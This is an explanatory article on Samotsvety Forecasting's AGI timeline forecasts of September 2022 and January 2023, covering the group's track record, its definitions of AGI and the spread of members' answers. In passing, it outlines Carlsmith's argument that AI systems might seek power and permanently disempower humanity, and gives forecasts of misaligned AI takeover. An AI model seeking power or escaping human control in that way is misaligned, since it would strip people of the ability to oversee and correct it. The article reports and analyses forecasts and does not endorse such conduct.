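# Samotsvety's forecasts of when AGI will arrive

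## Who are the Samotsvety forecasters?

Samotsvety Forecasting is a small group of forecasters best known for winning public forecasting competitions. In September 2022 and January 2023, it published estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive. Some researchers estimate this with models of computing power and research effort, but Samotsvety relied on the judgment of people who had done well at predicting other things. The forecasters answered different questions in the two rounds, and the panel changed slightly, but later writers have often treated the results as one forecast.

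The name is Russian for gemstones, and also belongs to a Soviet-era band, a confusion that Samotsvety jokes about on its home page.

### Origins and members

The group began on Foretell, a crowd-forecasting site piloted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Users gave probabilities on concrete, short-term questions about technology and security policy, and were scored for accuracy once the answers were known. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *progress open thread november 2020* (2020), one user reported reaching first place on the site by forecasting that China would not put an American company on a new blacklist before the US elections and that nobody would leak private messages taken in the July 2020 Twitter hack.

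*The Making of a Top Forecaster* (Pineda, 2020) reports that more than 500 forecasters had scores on 20 questions by November 2020, and that Nuño Sempere, a programmer and independent researcher, led the leaderboard. His teammates were Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland. Each week the three picked two questions, researched them separately, and met on Sunday for about an hour to argue over their estimates, which rarely agreed.

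Sempere told Pineda that he started from a base rate, meaning how often similar things had happened before (the outside view), and then adjusted for whatever made the case unusual (the inside view). When he could find no usable history, he sometimes used Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician. In Pineda's version, if something has failed to happen in each of the last *n* periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 1), so four quiet weeks give 20% for the fifth. (The textbook form is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives about 17%.) Some members later applied Laplace's rule to AGI, which has no past occurrences to count.

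Other forecasters joined by invitation. In the group's September 2022 post, *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, Lifland explained that the founders looked for very strong accuracy records and sensible comments, mostly on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. A few recruits came from Metaculus, a similar site, or from INFER (formerly Foretell). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, overstates the role of Metaculus when it describes the members as chosen for their performance on Metaculus and other platforms. Some strong forecasters also joined through social connections. Lifland acknowledged that this tilted the group somewhat towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats risks from AI as a priority.

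Samotsvety's track-record page lists sixteen people, including a doctoral student in machine learning, a finance professional, a former public health doctor and a philosopher. Half of them are superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015, gave that name to its most accurate 1–2% of participants. A successor company, Good Judgment Inc, still awards it. The page doesn't describe any of the three founders as a superforecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander was therefore using the word loosely when he called the group "some of the best superforecasters in the world", a line Samotsvety quotes on its home page.

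### Scores and competition results

The standard measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In an example from GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023), a forecaster gives 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no", and the answer turns out to be "yes". Both probabilities are off by 0.3, so the score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

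The members' scores from Good Judgment Open are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong answer scores 2, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. Many writers count only one side of a yes/no question, which halves every score. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses that scale, on which the worst score is 1.

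A raw Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions were, so Good Judgment Open also computes a relative score. The site takes a forecaster's average daily Brier score on a question, subtracts the crowd's median over the same days, and multiplies the result by the share of the question's days on which the forecaster had a live forecast. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the crowd. If the crowd's median score in the example was 0.32, the score for a 60% forecast, the relative score is 0.18 − 0.32 = −0.14 for someone who forecast throughout and −0.07 for someone who was active half the time. In a competition, the site adds up the relative scores across all questions and counts a skipped question as zero.

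Samotsvety's three founders also did well on INFER, where they entered as a team and won each of the first two seasons. Lower relative scores are better, and the team scored −0.912 in 2020 against −0.062 for the runner-up, and −3.259 in 2021 against −0.889. A panel that INFER called its Pro Forecasters scored −0.267 in 2021.

The 2021 figures have changed since the group first posted them. In an earlier version of the track record, where most of the profiles date from September 2022, Samotsvety gave the result as −2.43 against −1.039. The group does not explain the change in either version. If INFER sums scores over questions, as Good Judgment Open does, questions that resolved late would have changed the totals, and this probably accounts for the whole difference.

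Alexander also repeated the claim that the team was "around twice as good as the next-best team". That fits the older pair of numbers, but the newer pair would make it nearly four times as good, and the 2020 pair almost fifteen. These ratios don't mean much, and the team's first places are better evidence of its skill. A relative score measures distance from the crowd, so a runner-up who barely beat the crowd inflates the winner's ratio. Where scores add up over questions, a team can also increase its lead by answering more of them.

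Individual records on Good Judgment Open are easier to interpret because they show each member's average score alongside the crowd's median on the same questions. Jonathan Mann, the finance professional, averaged 0.156 where the median was 0.246, and his ratio of 0.63 is the best in the group. Yagudin averaged 0.185 against a median of 0.275, a ratio of 0.67, and Lifland averaged 0.23 against 0.301, a ratio of 0.76. All twelve members who report a ratio have one between 0.63 and 0.82.

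On yes/no questions, a person would match Yagudin's average score by putting about 70% on the right answer every time, and the median by putting about 63% on it. That difference is hard to notice on one question but adds up over many.

The members compiled these figures themselves, though from scores the platforms had calculated. A Vox article excerpted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions* also describes a strong record, reporting that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belong to the group and that the gap between them and fifth place is wider than the gap between fifth and tenth. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to AGI, since most of the questions behind the record, as Samotsvety (2023) noted, concerned geopolitics and technology and resolved within twelve months.

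Samotsvety has also worked on subjects other than AGI. Its list of posts starts in 2021 with a study of prediction markets that the founders wrote for the lending company Upstart. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, eight forecasters estimated the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the following month at 24 in a million. The list also includes a post-mortem by a member who had given an 81% probability to the wrong outcome in *Moore v. Harper*, a US Supreme Court case on election law.

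The group still exists in 2026, but it has not published much lately. The newest post in the feed that Samotsvety generated in May 2026 is from 22 October 2024, and gives seven members' probabilities for catastrophes that would kill more than a million people in a year. As of July 2026, Samotsvety was still inviting consulting requests on its home page, and Sempere still called it his forecasting group on *Forecasting*, a page on his website. Some members, including Lifland, have continued to forecast AI with other people.

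### What a timeline forecast is

In AI forecasting, a "timeline" is a spread of probability over the future years in which AGI might arrive. A forecaster can state it by giving the chance that AGI will have arrived by a certain year, or by giving the year by which that chance reaches a certain level. In an invented example, a forecaster might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2050. If asked for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, the same forecaster should answer 2050.

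That year is the forecaster's median. A forecaster with a median of 2050 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, and may put a good deal of probability on both the 2030s and the next century. People often read the median as a predicted date, which would be a much stronger claim.

The probability that AGI arrives by a given year can't fall as the year gets later, because an AGI that has arrived by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. It need not reach 100%. Someone who sees a 15% chance that a war or other catastrophe will permanently prevent AGI can't name a year by which AGI is 90% likely to arrive. Questions can also ask about a period such as "the next 20 years", whose final year depends on when the question was asked.

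In both rounds, Samotsvety used odds to combine its members' probabilities into a single forecast. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*), so 75% corresponds to odds of 3 and 20% to odds of 0.25.

### Who asked for the AGI forecasts

The first round of forecasts grew out of a book review. Lifland had reviewed *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book on the moral claims of future generations, and mentioned that his fellow forecasters took the danger of AI seizing power more seriously than he had expected. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked in the comments whether the group could share its numbers on AI timelines and AI takeover.

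Separately, the FTX Foundation asked for answers to three questions about AGI timelines and risk. The foundation was the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed two months after the forecasts appeared. Lifland combined its questions with two for Wildeford in one survey. This matters when quoting the results, because the "AGI" figures use the foundation's definition, while the timeline question for Wildeford asked about "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

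Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and is now called Epoch AI, prompted the second round by asking Samotsvety to update its estimates. Epoch was preparing a literature review on when transformative AI would arrive, which covered both quantitative models and forecasts based on expert judgment. The forecasters met on 21 January 2023 to discuss the question, and Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) published the answers three days later in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. According to the update, the panels for the two rounds overlapped heavily.

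The two publications are:

- **9 September 2022:** *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, by Lifland, from a survey of 11 forecasters.
- **24 January 2023:** *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, by Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, with forecasts from eight people.

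## What counted as AGI in each forecast?

The 2022 survey covered transformative AI and the FTX Foundation's version of AGI, both of which depend on how much AI changes the world. In 2023 the forecasters switched to a definition of AGI that depends only on what a machine can do. It was based on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

### Transformative AI

For Wildeford's question, Lifland asked for the probability of transformative AI by 2100, "barring pre-TAI catastrophe". He did not define transformative AI in Samotsvety's 2022 post, so he presumably meant the usual definition, AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That definition roughly specifies how large the change must be, but not how quickly it must happen. The industrial revolution took generations, so a forecaster has to decide how much of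 a similar change must have happened by 2100 to count.

The word "barring" makes the question conditional. Forecasters exclude futures in which a catastrophe comes before transformative AI, and give the probability across the rest. In an invented example, a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, and otherwise an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, should answer 80%. If transformative AI could not arrive by 2100 after a catastrophe, the unconditional chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

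Lifland pointed out that the foundation's AGI questions had no such condition. The 2023 forecasts apparently had none either, since two forecasters lowered their long-run probabilities to account for catastrophes that would permanently prevent AGI. Even someone who sees no difference between transformative AI and AGI should therefore give a somewhat higher probability on the transformative AI question.

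### The FTX Foundation's AGI

Lifland quoted only a short form of the foundation's definition. The full text is in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022). The announcement offered up to $1.5 million for work that changed the views on AI of the Future Fund, the foundation's grant-making programme for long-term causes. It was posted two weeks after Samotsvety's results, but Lifland's quotation matches its wording, so the forecasters probably had the same text or an earlier draft.

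The definition starts from an imagined world in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. For any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, and whole companies run with AI managers and AI workers. AGI means AI systems that "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)". Beckstead and colleagues thought that AI able to automate scientific and technological progress would probably qualify, even if people still did some jobs, such as giving emotional support.

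A forecaster has to estimate how much the imagined world would differ from today's before judging whether real AI will cause a change of similar size. The fund guessed that the difference would be "pretty large" but let contestants make their own assumptions. Elsewhere in the announcement, it suggested that advanced AI could push economic growth well above 10% a year. Two people with the same expectations about real AI could give different probabilities because one imagines a bigger transformation.

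The fund also warned that gross world product, the usual measure of the world economy, might stop being informative if events became strange enough. It therefore counted AGI as having arrived if AI caused human extinction or drastically reduced humanity's future potential, even if that AI could not hold a conversation.

The survey question was about AGI "being developed", but the definition refers to systems that power a transformation. On a strict reading, an unused laboratory system does not count, however capable, and the date of AGI includes the time businesses and governments take to start using the technology.

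### The adversarial Turing test

In January 2023, Samotsvety defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when someone develops a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against "a top-5% human", and it allowed this person to consult specialists in different fields. Judges in a Turing test question a machine and some humans, and try to tell which is which. In the adversarial version, the judges try to identify the machine and the humans try to prove they are human, and both act in good faith. A top-5% human is someone who answers general and specialist knowledge questions better than 95% of the population.

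The wording doesn't specify whether this person is a judge or one of the machine's human competitors, though "against" suggests a competitor. If so, the machine has to match people who can seek expert help, but a judge can't identify it just because it knows both tax law and organic chemistry, because the humans could get expert help with both.

The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. With ten judges and six human participants, it needs at least five judges to each rate it as more human than at least two of the humans. It would then pass even if the other five judges rated it the least human of all. On the natural reading, the five judges don't have to agree on which humans seemed less human.

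A machine could pass this test without being indistinguishable from a person. If the judges ranked the participants at random, each would have a 71% chance of placing the machine fifth or better, and with ten independent judges it would pass about 96% of the time. If the judges could partly recognise the machine, so that each had only a 50% chance of ranking it fifth or better, it would still pass about 62% of the time. Most of the difficulty comes from the people taking part and the time they have, not from the counting rule.

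### What the group changed from Metaculus

Samotsvety based its definition on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. "Long" meant that the machine had to talk to the judges for at least two hours. "Informed" meant that the judges and human participants were all experts on current AI and the ways it fails. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI*, a market where users bet on the answer, paraphrases the test more strictly, with PhD-level experts in AI as judges and PhD-level experts in a science or engineering field as human participants.

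In its 2023 definition, Samotsvety kept the adversarial part but replaced the two-hour minimum and the requirement for expertise in AI with a top-5% human who has expert help. Read literally, the definition sets no minimum length for the test, and short tests are much easier to pass. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations.

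The pass mark may have changed too. In one version of Barnett's criteria, the machine had to beat only 20% of the humans rather than a third. It is unclear whether Samotsvety raised the figure or copied a later wording. With six humans, the machine has to beat two under either rule, because 20% of six is 1.2, which rounds up to two. With five, it has to beat one under the 20% rule and two under the one-third rule.

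More importantly, Samotsvety changed what determines the date. Barnett's question resolves when a credible document reports that an AI has passed the test, whereas Samotsvety counts AGI as having arrived when someone develops a system that *could* pass, even if nobody runs the test. This avoids delays unrelated to the system's ability. Commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on a similar test, doubted that any company would train a system to lie well enough to pass. But without a test, no public event settles the forecast.

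### Reading the definition "in spirit"

The group knew that the definition had problems. On the day the forecasters met, Sempere argued in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (2023) that people might be able to identify AI systems long after they had become economically important. The title refers to the fictional test for detecting androids in the film *Blade Runner*.

A language model might fail the adversarial test because its prose is bland, it lacks information about recent news, or it can't read pictures made out of typed characters. An image model might draw hands and teeth badly. Sempere had used the image generator DALL-E 2 to add a white shirt to a picture of himself, and liked the result enough to use it on his social media profiles. The software's known weaknesses didn't make it less useful to him. He concluded that a machine able to pass the test "might take a really long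 time" to develop, even if AI had already had a large economic effect, and that he cared more about the economic effect.

Samotsvety told the forecasters to interpret the definition of AGI "in spirit" and not "as is". Under this instruction, a machine that matches a well-informed person in everything important presumably counts as AGI even if it has a recognisable writing style. So does one that fails to meet the literal definition only because it admits to being a machine. Without the instruction, the forecasters would partly have been predicting when developers would remove harmless quirks.

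Nobody wrote down what the spirit of the definition was, so one forecaster might picture a system that can do an office worker's job from start to finish, and another a system that can do original science. Their probabilities would then differ even if they agreed completely about the future of AI, and readers couldn't tell from the numbers that the two had different systems in mind.

It is also hard to say when such a forecast has come true. The creator of Manifold's market had the same problem and asked people not to trade until the rules were clearer. The creator would disregard a failed test if the judges had spotted the machine because it was too clever or too fast, but might also reject a machine that passed and then lost coherence after a couple of hours. Following the spirit of a definition can therefore make it stricter or looser. Unlike the market, Samotsvety appointed nobody to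 make the final decision.

There is no general agreement to settle the matter either. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, notes that serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

### Would another target have been better?

On the day Samotsvety published the update, Effective Altruism Forum commenter aogara called the adversarial Turing test an odd thing to forecast. One reason, which Sempere also gave, was that judges might still be able to unmask an AI that had already transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. aogara added that the test could also be too easy. An AI might pass it and have little economic effect because of regulation, or because it cost more than human labour. It might also pose little danger to humanity, for example because it did not pursue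 its own goals.

In the comments on Samotsvety's update, aogara suggested other targets:

- **Economic impact:** Forecasters could predict economic growth, or AI's share of the inputs to the economy. Anyone could check these figures every year, though they would probably lag behind the most advanced systems, which might be the most dangerous.
- **Catastrophe:** Forecasters could predict the loss of human control directly. Asking first about AGI, and then about the danger if AGI arrives, misses cases in which a system that doesn't meet the definition causes the catastrophe. But it is hard to choose between the date when humans lose power and an earlier point of no return.
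- **Energy use:** Barnett had another Metaculus question, on the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of the level in every earlier year. If AI seized the world's resources for its own purposes, the human economy might collapse while energy use soared, so this measure could register a takeover that GDP would miss.

Yagudin agreed with the criticism and pointed to the "in spirit" instruction, which he hoped had kept the forecasts from being about edge cases. A week later aogara accepted this but still thought people treated AGI too much as a single thing. An AI might have a large economic effect without being very dangerous, or the reverse, and language, vision and robotics might advance at different speeds. If so, the forecasters may have had no single idea of AGI to follow "in spirit".

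Sempere objected to GDP as a measure because it misses much of the value people get from things like Wikipedia. He also expected GPT-3 and its successors to run into the Jevons paradox, in which total use of a resource rises as it becomes more efficient to use, but he didn't explain how this would distort GDP.

The Wikipedia example is a good argument against using GDP to detect moderate benefits from AI. It is less convincing for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would be hard to miss even in poor statistics. Sempere's reply also does not address the energy proposal. The energy target could miss major changes, since AI could transform medicine or office work without anything close to a 30% jump in energy use, but anyone could tell whether that jump had happened. The group chose a target that is closer to what most people mean by AGI but cannot be checked.

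### One world, different answers

Toner argues that because current AI is strong at some tasks and weak at others, AI could meet different definitions of AGI many years apart. Three hypothetical futures show how this could happen with the definitions in Samotsvety's forecasts.

AI could be transformative without meeting the 2023 definition of AGI, even in spirit. For example, AI tools might speed up research so much that over several decades they change farming, medicine and energy as deeply as the industrial revolution changed manufacturing. People might still run the laboratories and do most jobs, and any judge might be able to tell the software from a person within minutes. These tools would also fall short of the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI if fully replacing human labour would have changed the world much more.

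In another scenario, companies with no human staff do most of the world's work for less than $25 an hour per job. Their systems write in a recognisable style, and none can talk convincingly about a childhood. This scenario meets the FTX Foundation's definition of AGI and counts as transformative AI. It doesn't meet the 2023 definition as written, though most of Samotsvety's forecasters would presumably have said that it did in spirit.

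In the last scenario, a laboratory builds a machine that passes the adversarial test easily but costs thousands of dollars an hour to run, and governments bar it from most jobs. The 2023 definition counts this machine as AGI from the day it exists, while both 2022 definitions count it only once it is cheap enough, and allowed in enough jobs, to change the economy. If that took ten years, a forecaster who predicted all this correctly would have given AGI dates ten years apart in the two rounds.

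## What did the September 2022 survey find?

In September 2022, eleven Samotsvety forecasters together gave AGI, as defined by the FTX Foundation, a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. They gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first. Individual answers varied widely, and the group published very little of its reasoning.

### How Lifland ran the survey

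Lifland sent the members five questions, three about when advanced AI would arrive and two about its dangers. Eleven people answered, probably including Lifland, since he thanked ten others by name in Samotsvety's post for their forecasts. For each question he published a pooled figure and the lowest and highest answers, but no individual forecasts. He left out the forecasters' reasons because they didn't have time to write them up.

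Most of the forecasters had at least read Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group discussed the report section by section over a few weekly meetings.

Carlsmith's argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it: (1) by 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and strategy, and that makes plans based on a realistic understanding of power; (2) people have strong incentives to build it; (3) making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use; (4) some of these systems seek power in very harmful ways; (5) humanity permanently loses control; and (6) the loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term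 potential. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Only the first step is about when advanced AI will arrive, and Carlsmith wrote little about it because he was more interested in the middle four. So the group's shared reading helped much more with the questions about danger than with those about dates. Lifland reported in his book review, *My take on What We Owe the Future*, that almost all the forecasters gave at least a 5% chance that AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

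About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI. Lifland, who gave himself as an example, had researched adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool) in his last year as an undergraduate, then worked at Ought, an organisation that applied AI to open-ended reasoning.

### The results

The table shows the answers to the three timeline questions. The subgroup consists of five forecasters who were not highly engaged in effective altruism before joining Samotsvety.

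| Question | All 11 | Subgroup of 5 | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |

The 11 forecasters gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) will take over by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, while the subgroup gave 14%. If AGI arrives by 2070, the 11 forecasters gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the subgroup gave 23%.

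To get the pooled figures, Lifland removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The ranges include the answers he removed.

The 20-year period ends in late 2042, so the AGI figures imply a 41% chance that AGI arrives between then and 2100, and a 27% chance that it arrives later or never. Lifland didn't ask for a median year. If the 41% were spread evenly, the total probability would reach 50% in about 2068. If AGI instead had the same chance of arriving in each year after 2042, given that it hadn't already arrived, it would do so in about 2062. The forecasters may have put more probability on the 2040s, which would make the median earlier.

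Lifland didn't ask about 2030 or 2050 either, so any Samotsvety forecast for those years comes from a later round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mixes up the rounds. It says the group removed extreme answers, which Lifland did in 2022, but the probability it gives for 2030 comes from the January 2023 update, in which the group doesn't mention removing any.

In a prize announcement written with colleagues, Nick Beckstead gave his own probabilities for almost the same AGI questions. He put AGI at 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100. Samotsvety's forecasts were 12 points higher for the earlier date and 13 points higher for the later one.

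### Lifland's reasons

The post refers readers to Lifland's book review for his reasoning. He gave transformative AI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe, which is close to the group's 81%.

Lifland started from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing transformative AI would need by comparing it with biological processes. In the report's most demanding comparison, developers have to match the computation done by every animal in history to copy natural selection. Even then, the report gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Lifland did not put much weight on the report as a whole, but he treated 50% as a soft lower bound.

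He also had reasons to expect it sooner. Developers could already train a model on many tasks with human feedback, and he gave a 10–15% chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. If the method did not work at first, they would have decades to improve it. AI had also begun to speed up AI research a little. Nvidia was using it to improve chip designs, and language models were making Google's programmers slightly more productive. Larger models and better data were still bringing big improvements, so he expected this help to grow.

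Finally, Lifland considered other people's forecasts. Most reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave more than a 50% chance that the kind of AI it describes would be feasible by 2070. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 67%, and Lifland thought that most of the people closest to being experts expected it sooner than he did. Lifland lowered his own estimate somewhat in case all of them were badly wrong.

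Most of this supports a high probability of AGI by 2100, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of AGI by 2042. It also doesn't explain why other forecasters gave 45% or 99.5%.

### Did effective altruism affect the answers?

Lifland calculated separate figures for the subgroup of five, most of whom had very little contact with effective altruism, though one agreed with its aims without being involved. He did this because forecasters who had spent years in the movement might have picked up its views on AI without examining them carefully.

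If the community had made its members expect AGI too soon, the subgroup should have given lower probabilities than the whole group on all three timeline questions. Its probability was six points lower for AGI in the next 20 years, but four points higher for AGI by 2100 and five points higher for transformative AI. The difference was larger on the two questions about danger, where the subgroup's odds were about half those of the whole group. Because the figures for all 11 forecasters include the subgroup, these comparisons understate how much it differed from the other six.

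Five people are too few to show much. Lifland's description suggests that he also removed the highest and lowest answers within the subgroup, so each of its figures would depend on only three answers. If one of those three people had doubled their odds of AGI within 20 years, for example by answering 41% instead of 26%, and theirs was still not the highest of the five answers, the subgroup's figure would have risen from 26% to about 31%, close to the whole group's.

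The subgroup was not a fully independent check either. Its members belonged to a group with many effective altruists, and several had become more involved in the movement since joining. Most had probably also read or skimmed Carlsmith's report. Any bias from the report or the meetings would appear in both sets of figures.

### Why 81% and 73% differ

The question about transformative AI, unlike the AGI questions, excluded futures in which a catastrophe came first. If the forecasters treated AGI and transformative AI as the same thing, and a catastrophe would rule it out until after 2100, the 73% for AGI should equal the 81% for transformative AI multiplied by the chance of no earlier catastrophe. That chance would be about 90% (0.73 / 0.81), which implies about a 10% chance of such a catastrophe. The subgroup's figures, 77% and 86%, also give about 10%.

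Some evidence supports this interpretation. In the comments on the post, Lifland described his 80% as a forecast of roughly AGI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe. He apparently saw little difference between the terms. In Samotsvety's January 2023 update, the two forecasters who allowed for catastrophes put the chance that AGI would ever arrive at only 80–90%, though one called the figure very uncertain.

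But the gap could exist even with no risk of catastrophe, because AI could be transformative without meeting the foundation's definition of AGI. If the forecasters followed the foundation's rule that extinction caused by AI counts as AGI, the 10% would have to come from other disasters, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

The calculation also assumes that AGI can't arrive by 2100 after a catastrophe. The survey question doesn't require the catastrophe to be permanent, and civilisation might recover in time. If AGI still had a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 after a catastrophe, the same results would imply almost a 20% chance of catastrophe.

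Dividing one pooled figure by another also doesn't give the group's pooled chance of catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 99% chance of transformative AI if there is none, and so a 79% chance of AGI. Another gives no chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance each to transformative AI and AGI. Pooling their forecasts by the geometric mean of odds gives about 91% for transformative AI and 66% for AGI. Dividing 66% by 91% implies a 27% chance of catastrophe, which is more than either forecaster believes.

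The highest answers also suggest that the forecasters did not all put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One person gave transformative AI a 99.5% chance, but nobody gave AGI by 2100 more than 80%. If that person treated the terms as equivalent and answered consistently, they must have put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or more. Otherwise, they either thought AGI was harder to reach than transformative AI or gave inconsistent answers.

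### How much the forecasters disagreed

A commenter on the post thought the ranges looked wide and asked whether this was normal for hard questions. Lifland replied that wide ranges were common on such questions, and that a very narrow one might have made him worry about herding, where forecasters follow one another instead of making up their own minds. On some questions, he said, most answers were fairly close together, with one or two outliers at each end.

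The results for AGI by 2100 fit that description. The 11 forecasters' answers ranged from 45% to 80%. Lifland removed the highest and lowest, and the remaining nine gave a pooled figure of 73%. The pooled figure could only be that high if at least six of the nine were above 60%. Including the 80% answer he removed, at least seven of the 11 forecasters therefore gave between 60% and 80%.

The published figures give less information about the 20-year question. The most sceptical forecaster put the chance of AGI arriving by late 2042 at 10%, while the most confident put it at more than two-thirds. The pooled forecast of 32% may not have been close to what most of them believed.

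Lifland's point about herding is reasonable, and the spread makes it unlikely that the forecasters simply copied one another. But wide disagreement isn't evidence that the pooled figure is accurate, and some of it may have come from different definitions of AGI.

Some of the spread may also reflect how unstable each person's estimate was. Carlsmith called his estimate of the risk from AI "highly-unstable", and wrote in a footnote to his report that it varied between about 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. If the forecasters' estimates were similarly unstable, they might have given quite different answers a week later.

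One reader asked how uncertain the forecasters were about their own probabilities. Lifland had not collected this information, so he answered only for himself, quoting his book review. His best guess for transformative AI by 2100 was 80%, but he could end up anywhere from 60% to 90% after more thought and discussion. He expected other people's opinions to affect his estimate less. If a survey found AI researchers giving fairly consistent answers that averaged 25% for AGI by 2100, he estimated that he would lower his own figure to 70%.

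## What did the January 2023 forecasts say?

In January 2023, eight Samotsvety forecasters gave an average 31% chance of AGI arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. AGI here means a machine that could pass the adversarial Turing test, interpreted "in spirit". Unlike in 2022, the group published each forecaster's answers, so readers can see where they disagreed but not why.

### The eight forecasts

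Each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI arriving by three different years, and the years by which that chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows their answers and the plain averages that Samotsvety published with them.

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | N/A |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
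| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | N/A |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| **Mean** | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The table has no F2, and the group doesn't explain why. It thanked ten people for joining the discussion or submitting forecasts, so two of them probably have no answers in the table. F2 may have come to the meeting without finishing the forecasts, or withdrawn them later. One more answer would not have moved the 2030 average far. The average would have been 28% if F2 had given a 5% chance, and 35% if F2 had given 70%.

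The group also doesn't specify whether "by 2030" means by the start or the end of that year. On average, the forecasters reached 10% in 2026 and 31% in 2030, a rise of about five points a year, so moving the deadline from the start of 2030 to the end could raise the average forecast by up to about five points. For F1, whose probability rises from 10% in 2028 to 39% in 2030, the increase could be about 15 points.

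On average, the forecasters gave a 31% chance of AGI arriving by 2030, 32% in the following two decades and 18% in the second half of the century. The remaining 19% covers later arrival or none. In the comments on Samotsvety's post, EdoArad plotted the answers and noticed that the probability of AGI arriving by a given year rises roughly with the logarithm of the time since 2022. On EdoArad's fitted line, each doubling of that time adds about 15 percentage points. The forecasters therefore thought AGI was much more likely to arrive in any given year of the late 2020s than in any given year of the 2060s.

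### Where the forecasters disagreed

Six of the eight median years lie between 2034 and 2039. The other two, F8's 2050 and F9's 2060, pull the mean up to 2041. The mean would be 2039 without F9, and 2037 without F8 and F9. The median of all eight is 2038.

Future Matters' *#7*, a newsletter issue that covered the update, reports that the group "places 10% on AGI by 2026, and 50% by 2041". This summarizes the averages accurately, but readers could take it to mean that the members agreed on those years. Epoch AI pooled the same answers by another method and reports a median of 2043, so three different years can be described as the group's median.

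F8 and F9 both gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, while F1 and F3 didn't reach 10% until later. F9 gave a 23% chance by 2030, only three points below F4's 26%, although F4's median is 21 years earlier. These two forecasts differ mostly after 2030. F9's probability rises by 21 points between 2030 and 2050, the smallest increase on the panel, while F4's rises by 32.

Median years can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. F8 gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and F9 gave it 44%, which is a small gap for a question this hard. But F9's probability rose so slowly that it didn't reach 50% until 2060, which put their medians ten years apart.

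F1's timetable is the strangest because it has the latest 10% year on the panel but the earliest median. F1's probability rises by 29 points in about two years, from 2028 to 2030, and then by only 11 points in the next four. F1 may have expected a particular generation of AI systems to succeed or fail around 2029. F1 may also have answered the questions about years separately from those about probabilities and never reconciled the two.

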